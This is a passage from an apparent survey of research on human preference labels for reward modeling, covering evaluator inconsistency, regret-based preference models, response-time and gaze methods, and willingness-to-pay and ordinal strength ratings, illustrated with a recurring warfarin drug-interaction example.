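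People were less consistent when judging chatbot answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

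The 68% figure measures how often two answers match, while the kidney results measure how often people depart from their usual answer, so the two are not directly comparable. If people give their usual answer 80% of the time, two answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The participants were therefore about as consistent as people who depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, which is only slightly more often than in the controversial kidney cases.

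Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, 20% received scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person had no real opinion, while the second may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

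In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a higher overall inconsistency rate in PluriHarms, 36%, but it includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful.

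The less consistent half of the evaluators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent evaluators changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. Which evaluators a developer excludes can therefore change what a model learns to refuse.

The consistent evaluators were not necessarily right. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Removing people at random would also overturn some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

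### Consistent judgments can still be wrong

Answers based on ignorance or bias can be as stable as answers based on knowledge. If half of the evaluators know about the interaction with warfarin and the other half always choose the fluent answer, repeating the question will produce the same even split, with each person giving the same answer both times. The developer will learn that people disagree persistently, but not whether they differ in their values or in what they know. If everyone is guessing, about half of the repeated answers will match the first ones, as they would in a near-tie.

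Evaluators can also apply the wrong criterion consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer wanted to know whether an answer was emotionally supportive. She may give the same ratings every time, and those ratings may reflect a real preference. Detecting the misunderstanding requires other evidence, such as an interview about how she interpreted the question.

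But a changed answer may be an improvement. An evaluator who looks up ibuprofen between sessions and switches to the plain answer lowers her consistency score. Filtering by consistency would penalize her but not a colleague who repeated the mistake. Some psychologists also argue that people construct preferences as they answer. If so, there may be no settled value to recover by repeating the question.

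### Changing how people choose

So far, the developer has used controlled changes to correct for how people choose. The developer can also try to change how people choose, so that their answers fit the model the developer plans to use. Researchers have tested this on comparisons of short stretches of behavior, such as a few moves by a vehicle in a game. Two people who value the same outcomes can disagree about such a comparison because they interpret the question differently.

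The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, meaning the rewards that each stretch earns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. In a task without randomness, a stretch $s$ that starts in one situation and ends in another has

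$$\text{regret}(s) = V^*_{\text{start}} - \big(\text{partial return}(s) + V^*_{\text{end}}\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward still obtainable from a situation.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is ten moves away. The most it can earn is 40 points. On one path, it drives two moves toward the destination. The partial return is −2 and the most it can still earn is 42, so the regret is 0. On another path, it drives two moves the wrong way and collects a coin. The partial return is −1 and the most it can still earn is 38, so the regret is 3. If the log odds of evaluators' choices equal the difference in partial return, 73% would choose the path that goes the wrong way. If the log odds equal the difference in regret, 95% would choose the path toward the destination.

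The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because it was still a poor decision. If two complete runs begin in the same situation and involve no randomness, the models make identical predictions. The distinction therefore matters less for single chatbot answers than for excerpts from long tasks.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than partial return did. They also proved that, given unlimited data, choices based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal behavior as the true one. Choices based on partial return do not guarantee this in some settings, for example when evaluators never make mistakes.

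In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) then tried to get people to choose as each model predicts. They taught participants how many points everything in the game was worth, so the true rewards were known, and tested three interventions. The first showed participants each path's partial return or regret. The second trained them to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

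The table compares each intervention with a control group. The last column shows whether reward functions learned from the choices led to near-optimal play more often.

| Intervention | Target model | Choices fit the target significantly better | Better learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
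| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | No | Yes |

Displaying the quantities is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the rewards. Developers could use training in practice, but it did not reliably help. People trained to use partial return did so, yet the reward functions learned from their choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to that model's identification problems. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. The control group's choices were already close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement.

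Rewording the question takes the least effort of these interventions, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up, including the effect of luck. The only significant shift was toward the regret model, which doesn't account for luck. The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves instead of using a statistical test.

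The participants also knew what everything in the game was worth, so the experiments tested how people turn known values into choices. Evaluators of medical answers may lack the relevant facts, even if their choices closely fit the developer's model. If people were trained to choose the longer answer, a model based on length would fit their choices almost perfectly. For the warfarin pair, asking "Which answer is safer for this patient?" could stop evaluators from grading bedside manner, but they wouldn't learn about the interaction from the question.

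## Measuring response time and gaze

A developer can also record what evaluators do while they decide. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one answer and to hesitate when the answers seem close. Timing them is easy, because the software only needs to log when each pair appears and when the evaluator responds. Response times and choices together can show how strongly an evaluator leans toward an answer and how much evidence she wants before choosing. But they measure the preference she felt, which can differ greatly from the value gap if she missed something.

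### The drift–diffusion model

Psychologists usually connect choices and response times through the drift–diffusion model, which dates from the 1970s. It describes a comparison of $A$ and $B$ as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero, rises when the evaluator notices something in favor of $A$, and falls when she notices something in favor of $B$. Its average rate of change is the drift, $v$. She chooses $A$ when the total reaches an upper boundary $b$, and $B$ when it reaches $-b$. A more cautious evaluator has a larger $b$. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so we can choose them to make the variance of the noise grow by 1 per unit of time.

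If $W$ is the running total, the average of $e^{-2vW}$ stays at 1 throughout, because the effects of drift and noise on it cancel exactly. When the evaluator stops, $W$ equals $b$ with some probability $p$ and $-b$ otherwise, so

$$p\,e^{-2bv} + (1-p)\,e^{2bv} = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \sigma(2bv).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log odds of $2bv$. Choices therefore reveal only the product of the boundary and the drift.

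The mean response time supplies a second equation. The total changes by $v$ per unit of time on average, so its average when the evaluator stops is $v$ times the mean time. That average also equals $bp - b(1-p)$, or $b\tanh(bv)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv),$$

or $b^2$ if the drift is zero. Two groups of evaluators can make the same choices at very different speeds:

| Boundary $b$ | Drift $v$ | Choose $A$ | Mean time |
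|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.16 |

The second group leans toward $A$ more than twice as strongly but decides on much less evidence. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell the groups apart. Knowing the mean response time $\mathbb{E}[T]$ as well lets the developer solve for both unknowns, using $b^2 = \ell\,\mathbb{E}[T]/(4p-2)$ and $v = \ell/(2b)$, where $\ell$ is the log odds.

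Suppose the drift is $k\Delta$, where $k$ is the rate at which an evaluator turns the value gap into evidence. The log odds are then $2bk\Delta$, so the attention multiplier $\beta$ equals $2bk$. Response times let the developer separate the boundary $b$ from the product $k\Delta$, but not $k$ from $\Delta$. If $k$ is the same for every pair, the developer can recover the relative sizes of the gaps even when evaluators are more cautious about some pairs than others. That would prevent reversals like the one in Xing's three-answer example, if differences in caution caused them. If $k$ varies because some flaws are harder to notice, response times are not enough to recover the relative sizes of the gaps.

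Response times can also reveal some defaults. Suppose the drift is zero but the evidence starts 0.2 of the way toward the answer on the left, with $b = 1$. Evaluators then choose the left answer 60% of the time, taking 0.85 units on average when they choose it and 1.12 when they don't. If a drift of 0.2 had produced the same 60%, both choices would take 0.99 units on average. But a preference for fluent writing may act through the drift, by making everything in the fluent answer seem more convincing, and then it doesn't produce this difference in times. Differences between people can also make one choice faster than the other.

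### Pooling people who differ

In the warfarin example, let $A$ be the fluent answer that recommends ibuprofen and $B$ the plain one. Suppose 80% of evaluators lean slightly toward $A$, with a drift of 0.5, while the other 20% know about the interaction and strongly prefer $B$, with a drift of −3. If everyone's boundary is 1, evaluators choose $A$ about 59% of the time. But the average drift is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$, which favors $B$. The choices would look the same if everyone leaned toward $A$ with a drift of 0.17, so we can't tell from choices alone even which answer people prefer on average.

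*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices amounts to applying the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, regardless of how strongly each person prefers them. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this holds in the limit of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. With fewer comparisons and a less flexible model, the rule is harder to identify.

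Response times reveal the difference in strength. In the warfarin example, people who choose the plain answer take 0.64 units on average, and those who choose the fluent one take 0.92. If everyone had the same drift, the two groups would take equally long. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate the average drift, even if every evaluator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

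Echenique and colleagues code a choice of $A$ as $+1$ and a choice of $B$ as $-1$, multiply each by a weight that depends on its response time, and average the results. When the boundary is 1, a choice made after 0.25 time units has a weight of 3. The weight falls to about 1 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at 1 unit and almost 0 at 2 units. They prove that the expected value of this weighted average equals the true average drift, however preferences vary across people.

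The weights depend on the boundary, which the developer has to estimate. In a very short time, drift hardly moves the evidence, so only an unusual run of noise can carry it to a boundary. The farther away the boundary is, the rarer very fast responses are. Echenique and colleagues use the fact that

$$\frac{-\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda T}]}{\sqrt{2\lambda}} \to b \quad \text{as } \lambda \to \infty,$$

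because a large $\lambda$ makes $e^{-\lambda T}$ negligible except for the shortest times. This converges slowly. They suggest a $\lambda$ of about 25 for 5,000 responses, and if the true boundary is 1 and the drift 0.2, the formula then gives 0.90. Combining the results for $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$ cancels most of the error and gives 1.00. When the pairs vary in their features, the method runs an ordinary regression of the weighted choices on the differences in features, which estimates the average person's weight on each feature.

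In theory, using response times could improve greatly on using choices alone. Echenique and colleagues cite a worst-case bound for any method that uses only choices. When the log odds of a choice equal 4 times the difference in utility, the best option can have at least 2.1 times the average utility of the option the method selects, even with unlimited data. With response times, that ratio falls to 1 if the drift–diffusion model is correct and everyone has the same boundary.

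They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of 1 to 365 days. They fitted each person's choices separately, averaged the results, and checked how well they could recover that average from anonymous choices, with and without response times. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, while the choice-only estimate leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees in the trade-off between money and delay. Response times therefore improved the estimate slightly, but because the target came from individual choices, the test does not check whether they recover anything that repeated choices by each person would miss.

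Averaging drifts across people also means comparing the strength of their preferences, which many economists consider impossible using choices alone. Echenique and colleagues argue that response times make the comparison possible. But it depends heavily on the assumption that everyone has the same boundary. If that is false, someone who decides quickly by temperament would count for more than a slower person who cares just as much.

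### How many comparisons times can save

Even when everyone has the same preferences, response times can reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes a known boundary of 1. The drift $v$ then equals the average choice, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, divided by the mean response time. The paper's variance formulas imply that, for a single repeated pair, one timed choice is as informative as $\sinh(2v)/(2v)$ untimed ones.

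| Drift $v$ | Share choosing the preferred answer | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 34 |

When 98% of evaluators agree, each choice adds little information, but how quickly they choose still indicates how strong the preference is. Near an even split, response times add almost nothing to what choices reveal about the drift. Response times therefore add the most information on pairs where the developer needs the least help, since near-ties and hidden differences both produce near-even splits.

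Sawarni and colleagues also train neural networks with timed choices. A developer rarely has enough responses to measure the mean response time for each pair, so their method predicts it and uses a training objective designed to keep small prediction errors from having much effect on the learned rewards. The method outperformed training on choices alone on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. An existing reward model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers simulated both the choices and the times from the drift–diffusion model. The experiment therefore shows only that the method works when people behave as the drift–diffusion model assumes.

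Real response times in simpler tasks provide better evidence. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used the same payment experiment and fitted a separate model to 100 choices by each person, including response times. The models predicted another 40 choices with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model fitted without times. Including times also made people appear more patient.

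*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a suitable group of comparisons. A group might contain only one evaluator's choices, so that a naturally slow person does not appear indifferent. If an evaluator takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of answers and 2.3 seconds for another, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair a larger score difference. It uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause has limited influence. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% as much data.

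Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. They suggest that the workers' other tasks, such as rating several qualities and writing justifications, may have obscured the time spent choosing. When the same method instead ranked comparisons by how many of four evaluators agreed, it improved a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. This version also matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement can make training more efficient without helping to identify what evaluators missed.

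### A task with known gaps

Testing whether response times contain information about the value gap itself requires comparisons with a known gap, such as those in the tilted-bar task that Xing analyzed. The average response time in that task was 2.2 seconds when both bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap, which includes its direction and size, but only 0.0001 bits about size alone. The second figure is near zero largely because the design made the better bar equally likely to be on either side, so knowing which side someone chose doesn't help to estimate how much better that bar was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about size, hundreds of times as much as the choice but still very little, since identifying one of the four possible sizes can take up to 2 bits. A developer would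 have to combine many responses to estimate the size.

Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to the gap. The participants' sensitivity varied sixfold, so someone who takes two seconds may be looking at a small gap or may be worse than others at judging angles.

Xing concludes that response times contain the information needed to distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that evaluators have not resolved. This is plausible in the bar task because everything relevant is on the screen and a larger gap looks larger. But judging a medical answer can depend on a fact that appears in neither answer.

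### Flaws that nobody notices

If an evaluator doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, that danger contributes nothing to her drift. The table shows what a developer would observe in four cases with a boundary of 1.

| Situation | Drift toward the plain answer | Choose the plain answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Nobody notices the danger, and the answers otherwise seem equal | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
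| Half notice it, and half prefer the fluent style | 2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 0.48 |
| Nobody notices it, and everyone prefers the fluent style | −2 | 2% | 0.48 |

For the pairs in the first two rows, the model predicts the same choices and the same distribution of response times, so no analysis of choices and response times could reveal which pair contains the hidden difference. Response times therefore don't help in the case that matters most for safety, where everyone overlooks a serious flaw.

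The third row is more encouraging because fast choices that split evenly suggest that people disagree, while slow ones suggest that individuals are unsure. A developer could ask the quick evaluators for their reasons and might learn about the ibuprofen from those who noticed it. But the response times would not show which group was right. People who prefer the fluent answer may choose it as fast as pharmacists reject it, and Echenique and colleagues' method would then give both groups equal weight.

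In the fourth row, evaluators quickly and almost unanimously make the wrong choice, preferring the dangerous answer. A developer who treats speed as a sign of a large value gap would train the reward model to favor it even more strongly. Response times are therefore most useful when evaluators can perceive everything relevant and differ mainly in how strongly they feel about it or how cautiously they choose.

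### Reading, distraction and caution

Evaluators must read two answers before comparing them, and reading can take much longer than deciding. In the first table of this section, the groups had mean times of 0.99 and 0.16. If the second group spent another 0.83 units reading, both would average 0.99, and the developer would conclude that their preferences were equally weak.

If reading adds the same amount of time to every response, a developer can estimate that amount and subtract it. Echenique and colleagues show how to do this by comparing the formula for the boundary at three values of $\lambda$ instead of two. Without the correction, the estimated boundary grows without limit as the sample size increases. The correction does not work if reading time varies between people or answers, as it usually does for text. Echenique and colleagues suggest treating text length as one of the features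 that affect the drift, but this requires knowing how length slows people down. People also judge as they read, so there may be no clear point where reading ends and deciding begins.

Response times vary widely even when the options have short descriptions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, asked 30 students to compare mobile phone contracts described by six numbers. Responses took 28.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 36.7 and a range from 1 to 110. Some of that variation presumably reflects how evenly matched the contracts were, but some may come from students calculating costs or losing concentration.

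A distraction can make a strong preference look weak. If an evaluator would have chosen after 0.25 units but answers a message first and responds after 2 units, the weight of her choice in Echenique and colleagues' average falls from 3 to almost nothing. An evaluator who picks an answer without reading it responds quickly, so she appears to have a very strong preference. If she always picks the answer on the left, randomizing the order of the answers makes her choices cancel out on average, but her fast responses still distort the estimated boundary.

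Boundaries also differ in ordinary use, since one evaluator may check everything twice and any evaluator may be more careful with medical advice than with a poem. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries vary, their estimate of the boundary approaches the lowest one in the population instead of the average. Suppose nearly everyone has a boundary of 1 but a few people have a boundary of 0.4. With enough data, the method would use 0.4 for everyone, and a careful evaluator's choice after 0.5 units of time would count for almost nothing when it should count for about 1.

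They recommend estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as each type of task or interface. This helps if people within a group are similar. An evaluator who becomes more cautious only when an answer looks suspicious would still be a problem, because her boundary depends on what she has noticed about that pair.

A developer can check for signs that the model doesn't fit by comparing fast and slow responses. If everyone has the same constant drift and boundary, the share choosing each answer should be the same in both groups. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan note that in some difficult tasks errors are faster than correct choices, and that psychologists account for this by letting the starting point of the evidence vary at random. Fast errors could also mean that people see the fluent style first and notice the medical problem later, so the drift changes direction while they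 read. These explanations have different implications for value, and the developer would need evidence other than response times to choose between them.

### Where evaluators look

Eye tracking gives more detail about what evaluators considered. In the bar task, Xing found that for a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. A full step in the true gap had only a slightly larger effect, 1.14. Xing interprets the association with gaze as a shift in the default, which a developer might subtract as with a position effect.

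That correction is right only if looking at a bar made people more likely to choose it. They may instead have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose, in which case subtracting the effect of gaze would remove part of the real preference. Xing's data can't be used to tell which happened, because nobody controlled where the participants looked. Some psychologists assume that gaze influences choice and use an attentional drift–diffusion model, in which the drift depends on which option a person is looking at.

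Gaze may also indicate which features matter to someone. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, students spent an average of 4.4 seconds per comparison looking at the monthly fee and 1.4 seconds looking at the initial deposit. The researchers treated longer attention as a sign of greater importance and report that adding gaze and response times helped them reconstruct the students' preferences. But a person may also look at a number for longer because it is hard to compare, even if it matters little to her. And when she compares two medical answers, the word "ibuprofen" could decide her choice even though she reads it in a fraction of a second.

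Two projects have used gaze to improve reward models for text. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, gave reward models eye-tracking features generated by models that predict how people read, which made the reward models significantly more accurate on existing preference datasets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, modeled attention as spread around the point where a person is looking, and also predicted preferences better than a baseline. Both projects measured agreement with recorded choices, not with deliberative values. Predicted gaze also contains no information about what a particular evaluator read, because software calculates it from the text.

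Recorded gaze can at least reveal some omissions. If an evaluator never looked at the line recommending ibuprofen, her choice did not take it into account, and the developer can discard the label or ask her to read the line. If she did look at it, the developer still does not know whether she recognized the danger.

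## Asking how strong a preference is and what it rests on

Evaluators can also say how much better they think an answer is, and why. Developers need to know this because training a language model often improves its answer to one prompt and worsens its answer to another, and a record of wins and losses does not show which effect matters more.

### Trading one prompt against another

Suppose two language models differ on only three prompts. When a user who takes warfarin asks what to take for back pain, model A recommends paracetamol and model B recommends ibuprofen. B writes a slightly better birthday message and a slightly better film summary. An evaluator who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin picks B's answer twice and A's once. If the safe medical answer is worth 100 points more and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is the better model by 99.6 points, although it loses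 two of the three comparisons.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses an example with these values to illustrate an impossibility theorem. An algorithm that is given only the winner of each comparison cannot always select the model that the developer would like best. In the proof, two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but prefer different models. One prefers model A because she cares most about the medical question, and the other prefers B because he cares most about style. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm must select the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. More labels do not help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

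Such trade-offs are common in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons it was higher than at the start.

The theorem assumes that evaluators choose without error. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if evaluators make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, we can already infer how far apart two options are in value from how often evaluators choose each one.

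Whitfill and Slocum reply that near-unanimous choices can have very different stakes. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to advice they can see is dangerous. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, so developers cannot observe a choice rate. Even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, an evaluator would pick the worse answer only once in about 22,000 comparisons when the gap is 10 points, so a direct comparison could hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100.

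### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask evaluators for their willingness to pay, a measure that economists use for goods without a market price. The evaluator picks the better answer and enters the most she would spend to get it instead of the other one. At any higher price, she would rather keep the money and accept the worse answer. If $w_i$ is the amount she would pay to replace answer $y_i$ with $y_i'$, the reward model learns scores that minimize

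$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

When several people judge the same pair, the score difference that minimizes this squared error is the average of the amounts they give. Suppose nine laypeople would each pay \$1 for the fluent answer about warfarin, and one pharmacist would pay \$50 for the plain one. A Bradley–Terry model scores the fluent answer higher because it wins 90% of the time. The squared-error model scores the plain answer higher by \$4.10. One person who notices a serious flaw can therefore outweigh nine who miss it, but so can one who exaggerates or mistypes an amount.

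The amounts also separate how much of the value gap an evaluator notices from how consistently she acts on it, which choices combine. Leaving defaults aside, suppose she notices a share $a$ of the gap and acts on what she notices with consistency $k$, so that $\beta = ak$. If she sees all 4 points of the warfarin gap but chooses erratically ($a = 1$, $k = 0.25$), she will report a gap of 4. If she sees only a quarter of it but chooses consistently ($a = 0.25$, $k = 1$), she will report a gap of 1. Her choices would be the same in both cases. But she would also report 1 if the true gap were 1 and she noticed all of it, so the developer learns the gap she perceives, $a\Delta$, and not the value gap. Response times are limited in a similar way as a sign of strength.

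Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate amounts for every pair, their method always selects the best available model. To test it, they hired five people, who judged over 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Nobody actually paid the stated amounts, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments are usually not very different. Some judgments used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money, and the dataset combines both types. The evaluators informally estimated that stating an amount made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer.

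A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information choices lack. However, their method has an advantage on this test because it trains the model to minimize squared error on amounts. Even if the amounts were unrelated to quality, the model could learn their typical size and avoid predictions that are far too large.

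They also report that the amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That does not follow, because the model allows any distribution of gaps across pairs.

A small experiment provides better evidence. Evaluators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each model as a whole. In 401 cases, training on amounts favored the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which total more than 100% because evaluators were sometimes indifferent. The amounts therefore helped predict people's overall judgments. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded one that gave promising results.

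They then fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters. When an existing reward model supplied exact strengths, training on them gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. The results with human data were more mixed:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the answer the evaluator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
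| Same, weighted by importance, as rated by an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on amounts does not get more comparisons right overall, but it does better on important ones and worse on matters of style. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Whitfill and Slocum give no error ranges and most of these figures are close to chance. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for departing from the original model. With a penalty one-tenth as large, the first row becomes 50% against 65%, and with a larger penalty both methods score 34%.

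### Money as a common scale

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because \$5 is worth exactly five times as much as \$1, whereas nobody knows how many improvements rated "slightly better" equal one rated "much better". Their proof assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to an evaluator, however much she has already spent, and that she values the answer as the developer intends. But a healthy evaluator might honestly pay nothing for safe advice about warfarin, because she will never take the drug.

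People with different incomes or habits may also state different amounts for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which model is best. But dividing each person's amounts by a different number changes how much influence each person has. If the pharmacist's amounts have a standard deviation of 10 and the laypeople's have one of 1, her \$50 becomes 5 while each layperson's \$1 becomes 1. The average then favors the dangerous answer by 0.4.

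The adjustment is right if the pharmacist states large amounts because she is rich, but wrong if she does so because she notices dangers that others miss. We cannot tell which from the amounts alone. Whitfill and Slocum aim to learn a single developer's preferences, which would avoid comparing people, but they pooled amounts from five evaluators, who agreed with each other about 67% of the time in a separate check.

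A developer who wants to serve a population with different tastes has to compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But users choose the medium summary over each of the others 50.3% of the time, so DPO favors it. The paper proves that no method can learn the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. Strength ratings could reveal that ranking, provided that one user's 4 means the same as another's.

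Without comparable preference strengths, a developer can still limit the loss of average value. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Nash learning achieves the smallest worst-case loss possible with comparisons alone. Linking pairs of labels from the same person also helps, because the developer can then estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for that variation.

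### Rating strength and confidence

Most datasets that record strength use verbal ratings instead of money, and developers have to decide what those ratings mean. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring larger score differences for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that such numbers are arbitrary. Their method learns cut-offs between the ratings from the data. If the score difference is $s$ and $\zeta_k$ is the cut-off above level $k$, then

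$$P(\text{rating at or below level } k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s).$$

Suppose the cut-offs are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. When one answer scores 1 point higher, evaluators call it "much better" 27% of the time, call it "slightly better" 35%, call the answers equal 20%, and prefer the other one 18%. On held-out data, Afsharrad and colleagues' models predicted ratings to within one level about 85% of the time.

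Using one set of cut-offs for everybody assumes that everybody uses the words in the same way. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, reports that its seven evaluators used "slightly", "clearly" and "much better" differently, even when they largely agreed on which video was better. A developer could learn separate cut-offs for each person, but would then have to determine, as with money, whether a person who often says "much better" uses the words differently or has stronger preferences.

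*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer ratings help a reward model generalize if the ratings are right on average across evaluators. This condition allows for individual errors that cancel out, but not for an error that all evaluators share.

Strength ratings can also lead developers to discard the wrong pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs rated "much better", because "slightly better" ratings were less consistent. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removes pairs with hidden differences along with near-ties.

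In Afsharrad and colleagues' scheme, the middle rating covers both evaluators who find two answers about equal and those who are unsure which is better. A separate question about confidence can help distinguish them. An evaluator can then say that she is sure the two paracetamol answers are nearly equal. For the warfarin pair, she can say that she doesn't know whether the drugs are safe together and that the difference between the answers could be large. This lets the developer send the warfarin pair to a pharmacist.

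Low confidence has other causes too. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), evaluators compared AI-generated music on quality and on how well each piece followed the instructions. They preferred different pieces on the two criteria in 718 of 4,027 votes, and were less confident in those cases. They may have understood both pieces well but been torn between the criteria.

Some developers let people decline to choose. If evaluators split evenly, each may be guessing, half may always prefer one answer and half the other, or all may see a tie that the form does not let them report. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference, and repeating the question shows how much of the disagreement persists. Developers need both to distinguish all three cases.

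Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. Their "abstain" category combines ties, refusals and pairs of answers that people cannot compare, so a developer looking for hidden differences would still need separate options for "equal" and "I can't tell".

### Choosing among three answers

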